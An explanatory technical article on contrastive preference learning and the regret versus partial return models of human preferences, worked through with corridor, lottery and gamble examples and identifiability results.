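# Contrastive preference learning and the regret model of human preferences

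## Learning behaviour from comparisons of trajectory segments

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains an artificial agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, from human judgements about which of two short pieces of behaviour is better. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. The method depends on the regret model of human preferences, the hypothesis that people favour the behaviour that departs less from the best decisions available. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed this model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, as an alternative to the usual assumption that people favour whichever behaviour collects more reward.

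Contrastive preference learning and the regret model both belong to a field called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often leads to behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted. Developers of language models have the same difficulty. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as the proxy they use because they cannot write a precise objective for what people want from an answer.

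### Values in a small corridor

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

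An agent moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The state is the agent's current cell, and the actions are left and right. Each action moves the agent one cell, except that going left in cell 0 leaves it where it was. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at cell 5, the goal. Transitions are deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The state value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. With γ set to 1, so that later steps count in full, an agent that always goes right has a value of −5 in cell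 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has a value of −30 there, and of −10 even in cell 4, right beside the goal.

Every finite discounted MDP has at least one policy that does best from every state (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, in the monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). V* and Q* denote the values of such an optimal policy. The corridor also has an optimal policy, which is to go right everywhere.

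The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

| Cell | V* | Q*, right | Q*, left | A*, right | A*, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | −6 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −4 | −4 | −6 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | −5 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
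| 5 (goal) | 0 | – | – | – | – |

In cell 3, for instance, going left gives a reward of −1 and puts the agent in cell 2, which has a value of −3. The total is −4, while the best possible return from cell 3 is −2, so the advantage of going left is −2. The agent wastes one step going left and another coming back. Bumping into the wall in cell 0 wastes only one step, so its advantage is −1.

An advantage is defined relative to a policy. Going right in cell 4 has an advantage of 0 relative to the optimal policy, but relative to the coin-tosser its advantage is −1 − (−10), or +9, because the coin-tosser often goes the wrong way from there.

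Discounting shrinks returns and keeps them finite. With γ at 0.9, V* in cell 0 is about −4.1 instead of −5, and an agent that walked left forever would have a return of −10 instead of minus infinity. Chen and colleagues use 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, as the time scale over which future rewards still matter. The effective horizon is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 200 steps when γ is 0.995, the value Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots.

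### From choices to a fitted score

A trajectory is the record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. In the corridor, one segment might run from cell 1 to cell 3 and another from cell 3 back to cell 1. A human rater compares two segments and picks the better one. The dataset stores each answer, without any rewards, as a triple (σ₁, σ₂, μ), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the segments and μ records the choice. μ is (1, 0) if the rater prefers σ₁, (0, 1) if the rater prefers σ₂, and (½, ½) for a tie.

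In the study by Christiano and colleagues, raters watched clips of one to two seconds and typically answered within three to five seconds. The team chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. They chose clips over single frames because a rater needs some time just to understand the situation, and judging a clip provides more information for the time spent.

To learn from such data one needs a formula for the probability of each answer. Nearly all the work in the field uses the same one. Suppose that each segment has a score g(σ), whatever that may be. Then

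P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp g(σ₁) / [exp g(σ₁) + exp g(σ₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(g(σ₁) − g(σ₂)))]

where σ₁ ≻ σ₂ means that the rater prefers σ₁. This is the logistic choice rule, or Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Psychologists and economists know it as the Luce–Shepard rule. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 4 gives 98 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

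Fitting the score means choosing the one that makes the recorded answers most probable, or equivalently the one that minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)]

with the sum running over all comparisons in the dataset. If the current score puts σ₁ ahead by 2 and the rater did prefer σ₁, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If the rater preferred σ₂, it adds 2.13, and the correction to the score difference is about seven times as large. The rater's inconsistency turns out to be useful here. If people choose σ₁ in seven out of ten showings of the same pair, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so the frequencies reveal how far apart the segments are as well as which one is ahead.

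The rule also implies that raters almost never make mistakes once the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random on any comparison, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 per cent. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, warns that unmodelled bias or irrationality in the rater can lead to poor inferences about what the rater wants.

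### Reward first, then a policy

By 2012, Akrour et al. and Wilson et al. had both used comparisons to learn behaviour, but on much smaller problems and with hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano et al. extended the approach to deep neural networks, and their two-stage method became the standard.

In the first stage, supervised learning fits a reward function to the comparisons. A segment's score is the sum of the predicted rewards along it. In the second stage, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward. The 2017 system ran both stages in a loop. The policy produced new trajectories, raters compared segments from them, and their answers updated the reward network while the policy continued training.

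In a set of simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The method equalled or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert the policy never got past the first level. The method could also teach behaviours that had no reward function. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour.

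The team had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the beginning, the reward network learned only part of the true reward, because those comparisons showed only the behaviour of an untrained agent. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies.

### The cost of the second stage

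Fitting a reward to labelled pairs is routine supervised learning, but the reinforcement learning that follows needs far more experience. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari policy for 50 million time steps, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at the games' 15 steps a second. In simulation, they put the computing bill for one run at about $25, less than the roughly $36 the labels would cost at the US minimum wage. A physical robot, however, has to gather its experience in real time. In experiments with simulated robot arms, Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with methods including PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO needed 3.84 million extra steps of interaction, which brought its total to between 4 and 25 times the data that CPL used.

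The standard pipeline for language models is demanding on hardware. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that it must hold four models in memory at once: the policy, a fixed reference copy, the reward model and a value model. It must also generate new text at every update.

Long tasks make matters worse because credit is harder to assign. An agent that finishes after 200 steps with a high total reward has no direct evidence of which steps produced it. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make the actions in well-rewarded trajectories more probable. In the simplest version, every action in a trajectory receives the same credit, so good and bad actions become more probable together, and only averaging over many trajectories separates them. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on the variance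 of such gradient estimates. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps when a whole trajectory earns a single reward of limited size. If rewards accumulate along the way, the standard bound grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task makes the bound eight times as high.

An upper bound only limits how noisy the gradients could be, but in their measurements on control tasks, gradients were also noisier at longer horizons. In a pendulum task, they compared PPO, which uses a critic (a learned estimate of V) to reduce the noise, with a method without a critic. With episodes of 5 steps, the method without a critic did better even at 4 trajectories per update. With episodes of 200 steps, it needed 65,536 trajectories per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic.

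A critic is usually trained to fit the value of each state to the reward plus the *estimated* value of the next state, so any error in the later estimate passes back to the earlier one. If each step back through the corridor adds 0.1 to the error, the estimate is too high by 0.1 for cell 4, 0.2 for cell 3 and 0.5 for cell 0. In a corridor of 500 steps, the estimate for the first cell would be too high by 50.

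*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) calls this the curse of horizon. The researchers built a harsher corridor, in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and lengthened it from 256 states to 4,096. As it grew, an algorithm with one-step targets deteriorated faster than one with 64-step targets. They also trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms and an imitation method on up to a billion recorded transitions from difficult simulated robot tasks. None solved all the tasks, and larger networks, which they tried with one method, did not fix the problem.

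Neither team was learning from human preferences, so these are problems of reinforcement learning in general. Learning the reward adds another problem, because the reward changes as new comparisons come in, while the policy is still being trained on it. Christiano and colleagues found training on learned rewards less stable than training on true ones, though about as good on average.

Developers have coped mainly by simplifying the problem. Hejna and colleagues point out that work on language models usually treats an entire response as one action with one reward, and that work on robots has mostly used compact descriptions of the state rather than camera images. CPL instead removes the second stage.

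### The score as an assumption about people

The logistic rule does not specify what the score is. Knox and colleagues call the cross-entropy loss "under-specified" until someone decides what makes one segment more likely to be preferred over another. *RENEW* (2026), for example, uses the rule for a different purpose, correcting a learned model of how the environment behaves with human comparisons.

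When Christiano and colleagues used the sum of rewards within the clip, they therefore assumed that their raters add up the good and bad things they see and ignore where the clip began or where it was heading. Their instructions encouraged this by telling contractors to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". Even so, in the racing game Enduro the raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained with a standard algorithm on the game's own reward, which random exploration seldom earned. In that game, the raters' departure from the assumed score did no harm and probably helped.

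If raters judge segments by one quantity and the formula contains another, the fitted function will still explain many of their answers, and the second stage will optimise it despite the error. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove the error, because it comes from the assumption about what the answers measure. If negated regret replaces the sum of rewards in the formula, the same answers, rule and loss produce a different function with a different meaning. This choice also determines whether a second stage is needed.

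## The partial return model and the regret model

Both models use the logistic rule, and they differ only in the score g(σ). Take a segment that visits states s₀ to sₙ and collects rewards r₀ to rₙ₋₁ along the way. Under the partial return model, its score is the sum of those rewards:

g(σ) = partial return(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

Under the regret model, the score is the segment's regret with the sign reversed. Regret measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. With logistic(x) standing for 1 / [1 + exp(−x)], the two predictions are:

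Partial return model: P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(partial return(σ₁) − partial return(σ₂))

Regret model: P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

The segments swap places in the second formula because less regret is better. Partial return is still more common, but *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats both models as mainstream.

This regret is measured for a recorded segment, whereas regret in online learning theory is a learner's total shortfall over a whole run of training. For example, *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares each policy the learner used over K episodes with the best possible policy.

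### Regret when nothing is left to chance

Knox and colleagues begin with deterministic environments. Before a step, the best return the agent can still get is V*(sₜ). After the step it has collected rₜ, and the best it can get from then on is V*(sₜ₊₁). The regret of the step is the difference:

V*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)]

An optimal action loses nothing, so its regret is zero. Any other action has positive regret.

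The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. With two steps, that gives

V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁) + V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)

The value of the middle state appears once with a minus and once with a plus, so it cancels. In a longer segment, the values of all the states between the first and the last cancel in the same way. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is

deterministic regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − [partial return(σ) + V*(sₙ)]

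Partial return is one of three terms in deterministic regret. The other two describe how good the agent's position was at the start and end of the segment. Knox and colleagues also define a more general score, with an adjustable weight on each term. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 on the start value, partial return and end value give the partial return model, and weights of −1, 1 and 1 give the regret model. They also considered an intermediate model, with weights of 0, 1 and 1, because they found it plausible that raters pay attention to where a segment ends but forget where it began.

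The two extra terms make regret harder to compute. Partial return requires only the segment and a reward function, but V* depends on rewards and transitions far outside the segment, and it changes whenever the reward function does. An algorithm that fits a reward function under the regret model must therefore keep re-estimating V* as it learns. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, learning with regret needed fewer comparisons but more computing time than learning with partial return.

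### Two walks along the corridor

Each step in the corridor has a reward of −1, and the goal is cell 5. We can compare an agent that walks from cell 2 to cell 4 with one that walks from cell 4 to cell 2.

| Segment | V*(start) | Partial return | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 → 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 |
| 4 → 3 → 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4 |

Both segments take two steps, so both have a partial return of −2, and the partial return model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that a rater will prefer the walk towards the goal with probability logistic(4), or about 0.98. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show a pair of segments with these same partial returns and regrets on a small grid, and suspect that their readers will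 agree with the regret model.

The figure of 0.98 depends on the units of reward. If the penalty for each step were half as large, the regret of the walk away from the goal would be 2 and the prediction would fall to 0.88. If the penalty were twice as large, the prediction would rise above 0.999. The partial return model predicts 0.5 in every case. In practice, fitting the reward function to the answers also sets the scale of the reward.

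The models can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose one segment starts in cell 4 and reaches the goal in one step, after which nothing more happens, while the other goes from cell 2 to cell 4. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so the partial return model gives the first segment a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. But the first agent has the higher return only because it started closer to the goal. Both agents acted optimally, so both regrets are zero and the regret model predicts a tie.

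By the same reasoning, the regret model predicts a tie between a walk from cell 0 to cell 2 and a walk from cell 2 to cell 4. A rater who ignored where each walk began would favour the second, because it ends closer to the goal. With weights of 0, 1 and 1, the walks score −5 and −3, so the probability that this rater prefers the second is 88 per cent.

Tied partial returns are common wherever rewards are rare or constant. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Two segments that stop short of the goal have the same partial return, even if one heads towards it and the other away. Knox and colleagues add chess, go and football, where the reward stays the same until the end, and any task in which the aim is to finish quickly. In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human rater with a program that answered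 according to the game's own score. In Atari games with rare rewards, the program often declared a tie because neither clip contained a reward. They noted that ties never made up a large majority of the data, and that a reward network can learn from them as long as they are not too common. This applies to a program that judges by the score, but a human rater shown the same two clips may well prefer one, and the partial return model can't account for that preference with the game's score as the reward.

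In the discounted versions of the models, the first step of a segment counts in full, and later steps and V* are discounted as usual. With γ at 0.9, the regret of walking from cell 4 to cell 2 drops from 4 to about 3.1, and the predicted preference drops from 98 to 96 per cent. Hejna and colleagues use a discounted form for CPL. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out of their sum, which implies that the rater doesn't care when in the clip something happens, though they thought a discount would also be reasonable. Knox and colleagues are more wary of discounting because psychologists and economists have found that people don't generally discount the future exponentially, so a fixed γ below 1 could misdescribe the rater.

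### A car and a brick wall

Knox and colleagues also compare two clips of a car speeding near a brick wall. In one, the car starts in a safe position and drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out likely to crash but ends up with only a scrape.

Suppose that a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100. By the end of the first clip, the crash is unavoidable, and in the second clip, a scrape is the best possible result. The first clip has a partial return of 0, because the crash hasn't happened yet, and the second has a partial return of −1. The partial return model therefore predicts a 73 per cent chance that the rater prefers the first clip. The regret of the first clip is 0 − (0 − 100), or 100, and the regret of the second is −1 − (−1 + 0), or 0. Under the regret model, the rater is practically certain to prefer the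 second clip.

A rater who literally followed the 2017 instruction to judge only what the clip shows would have to choose the first clip. Probably few people would. But the example is an extreme case, built so that the models make different predictions, and it doesn't show how often their predictions differ for ordinary pairs of clips.

### Taking luck out of regret

In both the corridor and the car example, each action has only one possible result. When results depend partly on chance, a good action can turn out badly, and the bad result then increases the segment's deterministic regret. An optimal segment can even have more deterministic regret than a suboptimal one.

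To correct this, Knox and colleagues isolate the effect of chance. Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the average of rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) over everything that might follow the action. The luck in a step is what actually followed minus that average:

luck = [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)] − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)

They add this luck to the deterministic regret of the step:

V*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)] + [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)] − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) = V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)

The reward received and the next state both cancel. The right-hand side is −A*(sₜ, aₜ), the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, and the general definition of regret follows:

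regret(σ) = −[A*(s₀, a₀) + A*(s₁, a₁) + … + A*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

In the corridor this gives the same answer as before. Going left has an advantage of −2 in each of cells 4 and 3, so the regret is 4. The two definitions agree in any deterministic environment because the luck is zero. In a stochastic environment, the luck in an action averages to zero over many repetitions, but it can be very large in a single clip.

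Knox and colleagues mention the example of a lottery ticket, which shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a 1 in 100 chance of winning 100, and the episode ends with the draw. The average winnings are 1, so buying a ticket loses 1 on average. The best decision is not to buy, which has a value of 0.

| What happens | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Luck | Regret |
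|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket that loses | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Ticket that wins | 98 | −98 | 99 | 1 |

Under the partial return model, a rater almost certainly prefers the winning ticket to no ticket. Under the regret model, the rater prefers no ticket with 73 per cent probability, whether or not the ticket won, and is indifferent between a winning ticket and a losing one. That indifference makes sense if the rater is judging the decision to buy, but it seems much less likely if someone simply asks the rater which clip they like better.

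Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that the two kinds of judgement carry different information. Judgements by partial return show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while judgements by regret show that buying a ticket is a mistake. A learner given both kinds, labelled by type, would have more information than a learner given only one.

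They also base a third model on deterministic regret with its sign reversed, which equals the partial return plus V*(end) minus V*(start). They call this quantity the change in expected return. To distinguish this model from the regret model, they use a grid on which a vehicle receives a reward of 50 for reaching its destination. A vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel chosen at random, and in one version the wrong exit means hitting a sheep, which gives a reward of −50 and ends the episode. Taking a tunnel is a good gamble only when the destination is far away. A rater who judges by the change in expected return favours the vehicle that ends up in the better position, while one who judges by regret favours the vehicle that made the better choice.

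Human raters in the experiments were asked a question worded to suit each model. The question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for the change in expected return. The last wording encourages raters to consider both what happens in the clip and where the vehicle ends up.

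### When the models agree

The two models make identical predictions if both segments start in the same state, all transitions are deterministic and both segments end in terminal states. With a shared start state, V*(s₀) cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. No reward follows a terminal state, so both end values are zero and only the partial returns remain.

Suppose two agents start in cell 3 of the corridor. One goes straight to the goal in two steps. The other first steps back to cell 2 and needs four. Their partial returns are −2 and −4 and their regrets are 0 and 2, so both models give the direct route an 88 per cent chance of being preferred.

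The two models can disagree if any of the three conditions fails. The lottery clips start in the same state and end in terminal states, but the models disagree about them because the draw is random. Two clips that start in the same state but stop before a terminal state can leave the agents in very different positions, which partial return doesn't count. If the clips start in different states, an agent can get a higher partial return just by starting closer to the goal.

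The models are therefore most likely to agree on complete attempts at the same task and least likely on short clips cut from different places. Christiano and colleagues used such clips, which generally started from different states because the team didn't assume it could reset the environment to a chosen state.

### What the regret model assumes about the rater

Knox and colleagues name three assumptions behind the regret model. The partial return model shares the first, logistic noise. This assumption can't be exactly right, because it predicts that a rater will choose the wrong corridor walk about 2 per cent of the time and err just as often on two long, cluttered clips whose regrets also differ by 4. But Knox and colleagues' proof that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited comparisons determine the set of optimal policies, doesn't need the logistic curve. It only requires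 that the rater choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose either segment equally often when the regrets are equal.

The regret model also assumes that raters can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true when the rater has little expertise. They compare this assumption to a common one in imitation learning, that people can demonstrate a task optimally or nearly so.

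Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, consider the regret model too demanding, because a rater who doesn't know the best policy can't meaningfully estimate how far a segment departs from it. In a complicated environment, the rater would have to understand everything the agent might have done. In their model, the rater only has to judge how well the policy shown would do if it continued, which can partly be inferred from watching it. They trained their simulated robots on preferences computed from a formula, so the experiments don't show which judgement people find easier.

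Other papers change the standard of comparison. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) replaces V*(end) with the rater's own estimate of what comes next, which may rest on false beliefs about the environment. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the regret depend on the policy that produced the behaviour.

The objection is strongest where poor behaviour looks like good behaviour. It is weaker in the corridor, where a rater can see that an agent is walking away from the exit without knowing the value function. Many tasks fall in between, including the grid world that Knox and colleagues designed for their human study so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move from most positions was not.

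Calculating regret differs from having an impression of it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to calculate regret and another ten to calculate partial return, then moved both groups to an unfamiliar grid world. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason, and suggest that future training should encourage quick, intuitive judgements.

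The last assumption is that raters prefer a good decision to a lucky result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use. Knox and colleagues suggest deterministic regret for raters who judge by results in an environment with chance. It keeps the start and end values but doesn't remove the effect of luck. They collected their own human preferences in a deterministic task, where both forms of regret are equal. These preferences can be used to test whether regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but not whether people would forgive a good decision that turned out badly.

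## What unlimited comparisons reveal under each model

A preference model can describe raters accurately and still be a poor basis for learning, because the raters' answers may not contain enough information about the task. Knox and colleagues check for this by assuming unlimited data. If a learner still can't find the best behaviour, collecting more answers won't help.

In their definition of identifiability, the learner is given the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, but not its reward function or discount factor. All segments have the same length, and every possible pair of them appears in the dataset infinitely many times. A preference model labels each comparison using the true reward function and discount factor. The learner then uses the same model to find the reward function and discount factor that best fit the labels. The model is identifiable if, for any task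 and segment length, every best fit has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward function and discount factor.

The fitted reward function doesn't have to equal the true one. For example, doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such ambiguity is harmless as long as every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in its intended use.

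### From zero regret to the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. With unlimited data, a reward function minimizes the cross-entropy loss only if it predicts the right preference probability for every pair of segments. The true reward function does this, so any other reward function that minimizes the loss must predict the same probabilities.

Under the regret model, the rater is more likely to prefer the segment with less regret, so the preference probabilities rank the segments by regret. Two reward functions that predict the same probabilities therefore rank all segments the same way.

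Every state has at least one optimal action, and only optimal actions have zero regret. The most preferred segments, which are all tied, are therefore exactly those in which every action is optimal.

The top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state. If an action is optimal in a state, a segment can start there with that action and continue optimally, so the action appears in a top-ranked segment, whereas a suboptimal action never does. The optimal policies are therefore those that, in each state, only use actions that top-ranked segments take there.

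The corridor has ten one-step segments that start outside the goal. The five that go right have zero regret and tie for first. Going left in cell 0 comes next, with a regret of 1, and going left in the other four cells comes last, with a regret of 2. Any reward function that reproduces this ranking makes going right the only optimal action in every cell.

Partial return has no counterpart to zero regret, because a segment can rank high or low simply because of where it started.

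### A gamble with the same answers and a different best action

Knox and colleagues' first counterexample to partial return involves a rater who never makes mistakes. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing gives a reward of −10. If winning gives +11, the gamble is worth +0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning gives +9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe.

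| Segment | Partial return (win = 11) | Partial return (win = 9) | Regret (win = 11) | Regret (win = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Play safe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |

A rater who judges by partial return ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing third in both tasks. The ranking would be the same whether winning had a reward of 1 or 1,000, so even unlimited comparisons from this rater can't show whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges by regret prefers gambling to playing safe in the first task, whether the gamble wins or loses, and prefers playing safe in the second.

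Economists would say the partial return answers reveal only an ordinal utility function, which ranks outcomes. Deciding whether a risk is worth taking requires a cardinal utility function, which also gives the size of the gaps between outcomes. In the gamble, the choice depends on whether the gap between winning and playing safe is larger than the gap between playing safe and losing.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices between lotteries can supply this information. Suppose the rater compares playing safe with a gamble whose odds can vary. Winning must be worth 11 if the rater is indifferent when the chance of winning is 47.6 per cent, and 9 if the rater is indifferent at 52.6 per cent. Skalse and colleagues apply the same idea to whole trajectories and prove that comparisons between lotteries over them determine the reward function, apart from its scale,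 the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach, and a change called potential shaping. Potential shaping gives each state a number and adds to each reward the discounted number of the next state minus the number of the current one. These additions telescope along a trajectory, so they don't affect which policies are optimal.

Regret has this advantage because it depends on everything that might follow from an action, which makes each comparison a choice between lotteries. Deterministic regret, which doesn't correct for luck, lacks this advantage. It ranks the three segments in the gamble in the same order as partial return does, whatever the reward for winning. The theorem therefore requires the correction for luck in any task that involves chance.

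Partial return can also fail in a task without chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, with the numbers changed slightly, an agent at a fork can quit immediately for a reward of −10 or take a path of two ordinary steps. If each step has a reward of −4, the path totals −8 and is the better choice. If each has a reward of −6, the path totals −12 and quitting is better. A one-step clip shows either an ordinary step or the act of quitting, never the whole path, so a rater who judges by partial return prefers the ordinary step in both tasks. Longer clips don't solve the problem in general, because for any clip length there is a task whose path is one step longer. Regret avoids the problem because quitting has a regret of 2 in the first task and 0 in the second.

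### Reversing the goal with a constant

Adding the same constant to every reward changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount. The difference between the returns stays the same, and so does the probability of each answer, even if the rater makes mistakes.

In the corridor, we can add 2 to every reward, so that each step gives +1 instead of −1. All two-step walks that stop short of the goal now have a partial return of +2 instead of −2, so the partial return model still predicts a tie between any two of them. But the agent now earns reward at every step until it reaches the goal. With γ at 0.9, wandering forever is worth 10, while entering the goal from cell 4 is worth only 1. The best policy is now to stay out of the goal, even though the comparisons are the same as before.

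Under the regret model, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 can change which clip a rater prefers. Suppose the agent starts in cell 4 and enters the goal in one single-step clip but turns back in another. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, turning back has a regret of about 1.7, so a rater prefers entering the goal with 85 per cent probability. With +1 per step, turning back has no regret and entering the goal has a regret of 9, so the rater almost always prefers turning back.

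This problem only arises in variable-horizon tasks, where trajectories from the same state can have different lengths. If every episode lasts 100 steps, adding 2 to each reward raises the undiscounted return of every policy by 200 and leaves their ranking unchanged. But many ordinary tasks have a variable horizon because they end when the agent succeeds or fails.

The developers of imitation, a software library for reward and imitation learning, give two standard examples. In MountainCar, an episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, and in CartPole it ends when a pole falls over. A learner can solve either task by getting only the sign of the reward right. A constant negative reward gets the car to the top quickly, and a constant positive reward keeps the pole up. An algorithm that happens to favour the right sign can therefore look good without having learned much from its data,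 so by default the library blocks several of its algorithms, including the one based on Christiano and colleagues' method, from training on variable-horizon tasks. Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes so that the end of an episode wouldn't give the agent information about its task.

The problem also depends on comparing clips of equal length. Suppose a rater compares one step in the corridor with two. With a reward of −1 per step, the partial return model gives the shorter clip a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and with +1 per step it gives the longer clip the same chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that if answers follow the logistic rule, unlimited comparisons between clips of all lengths determine the reward of every possible transition. As a practical remedy that works on the same principle, Knox and colleagues propose adding steps with zero reward after an episode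 ends.

### Clips too short to show the discount factor

The partial return of a two-step segment is r₀ + γr₁, so comparisons between such segments contain information about γ. With only one step, the partial return is r₀, which does not depend on γ.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait one step for a reward of 2. With γ at 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8 and is the better choice. With γ at 0.4, waiting is worth 0.8, so the agent should take the immediate reward. The one-step segments have rewards of 1, 0 and 2 in both cases, so their comparisons under the partial return model are identical, with or without noise. Under the regret model, taking the immediate reward has a regret of 0.8 when γ is 0.9 and none when γ is 0.4.

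One-step segments are common in practice because work on language models usually treats a whole answer as one action. The discount factor then has to come from another source, and Skalse and colleagues assume throughout that it is known.

Even the regret model doesn't always reveal the discount factor. In the corridor, we could replace each reward with the action's optimal advantage, so that going right earns 0 and going left earns −2, or −1 in cell 0. Every state then has an optimal value of 0, and Knox and colleagues show that γ no longer affects which actions are best. One-step regrets are the same as before for any γ. A learner may therefore infer the wrong rewards and discount factor, but together they still produce the right policy, which is all the definition requires.

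### What mistakes can reveal

Noise helps with the gamble but not with the constant shift or one-step discounting, where the choice probabilities are identical. Under the logistic rule, a rater who judges by partial return would choose playing safe over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 showings, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100. Unlimited data would reveal this difference, but any realistic dataset would be too small to show it.

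The information is much easier to extract if the rater is noisier. Suppose the stakes are a tenth as large, so that losing has a reward of −1. The rater now prefers playing safe to losing 73 per cent of the time. The rater prefers winning to playing safe 75 per cent of the time if a win has a reward of 1.1, and 71 per cent of the time if it has a reward of 0.9. The agent should gamble only if the rater prefers winning to playing safe more than 73 per cent of the time.

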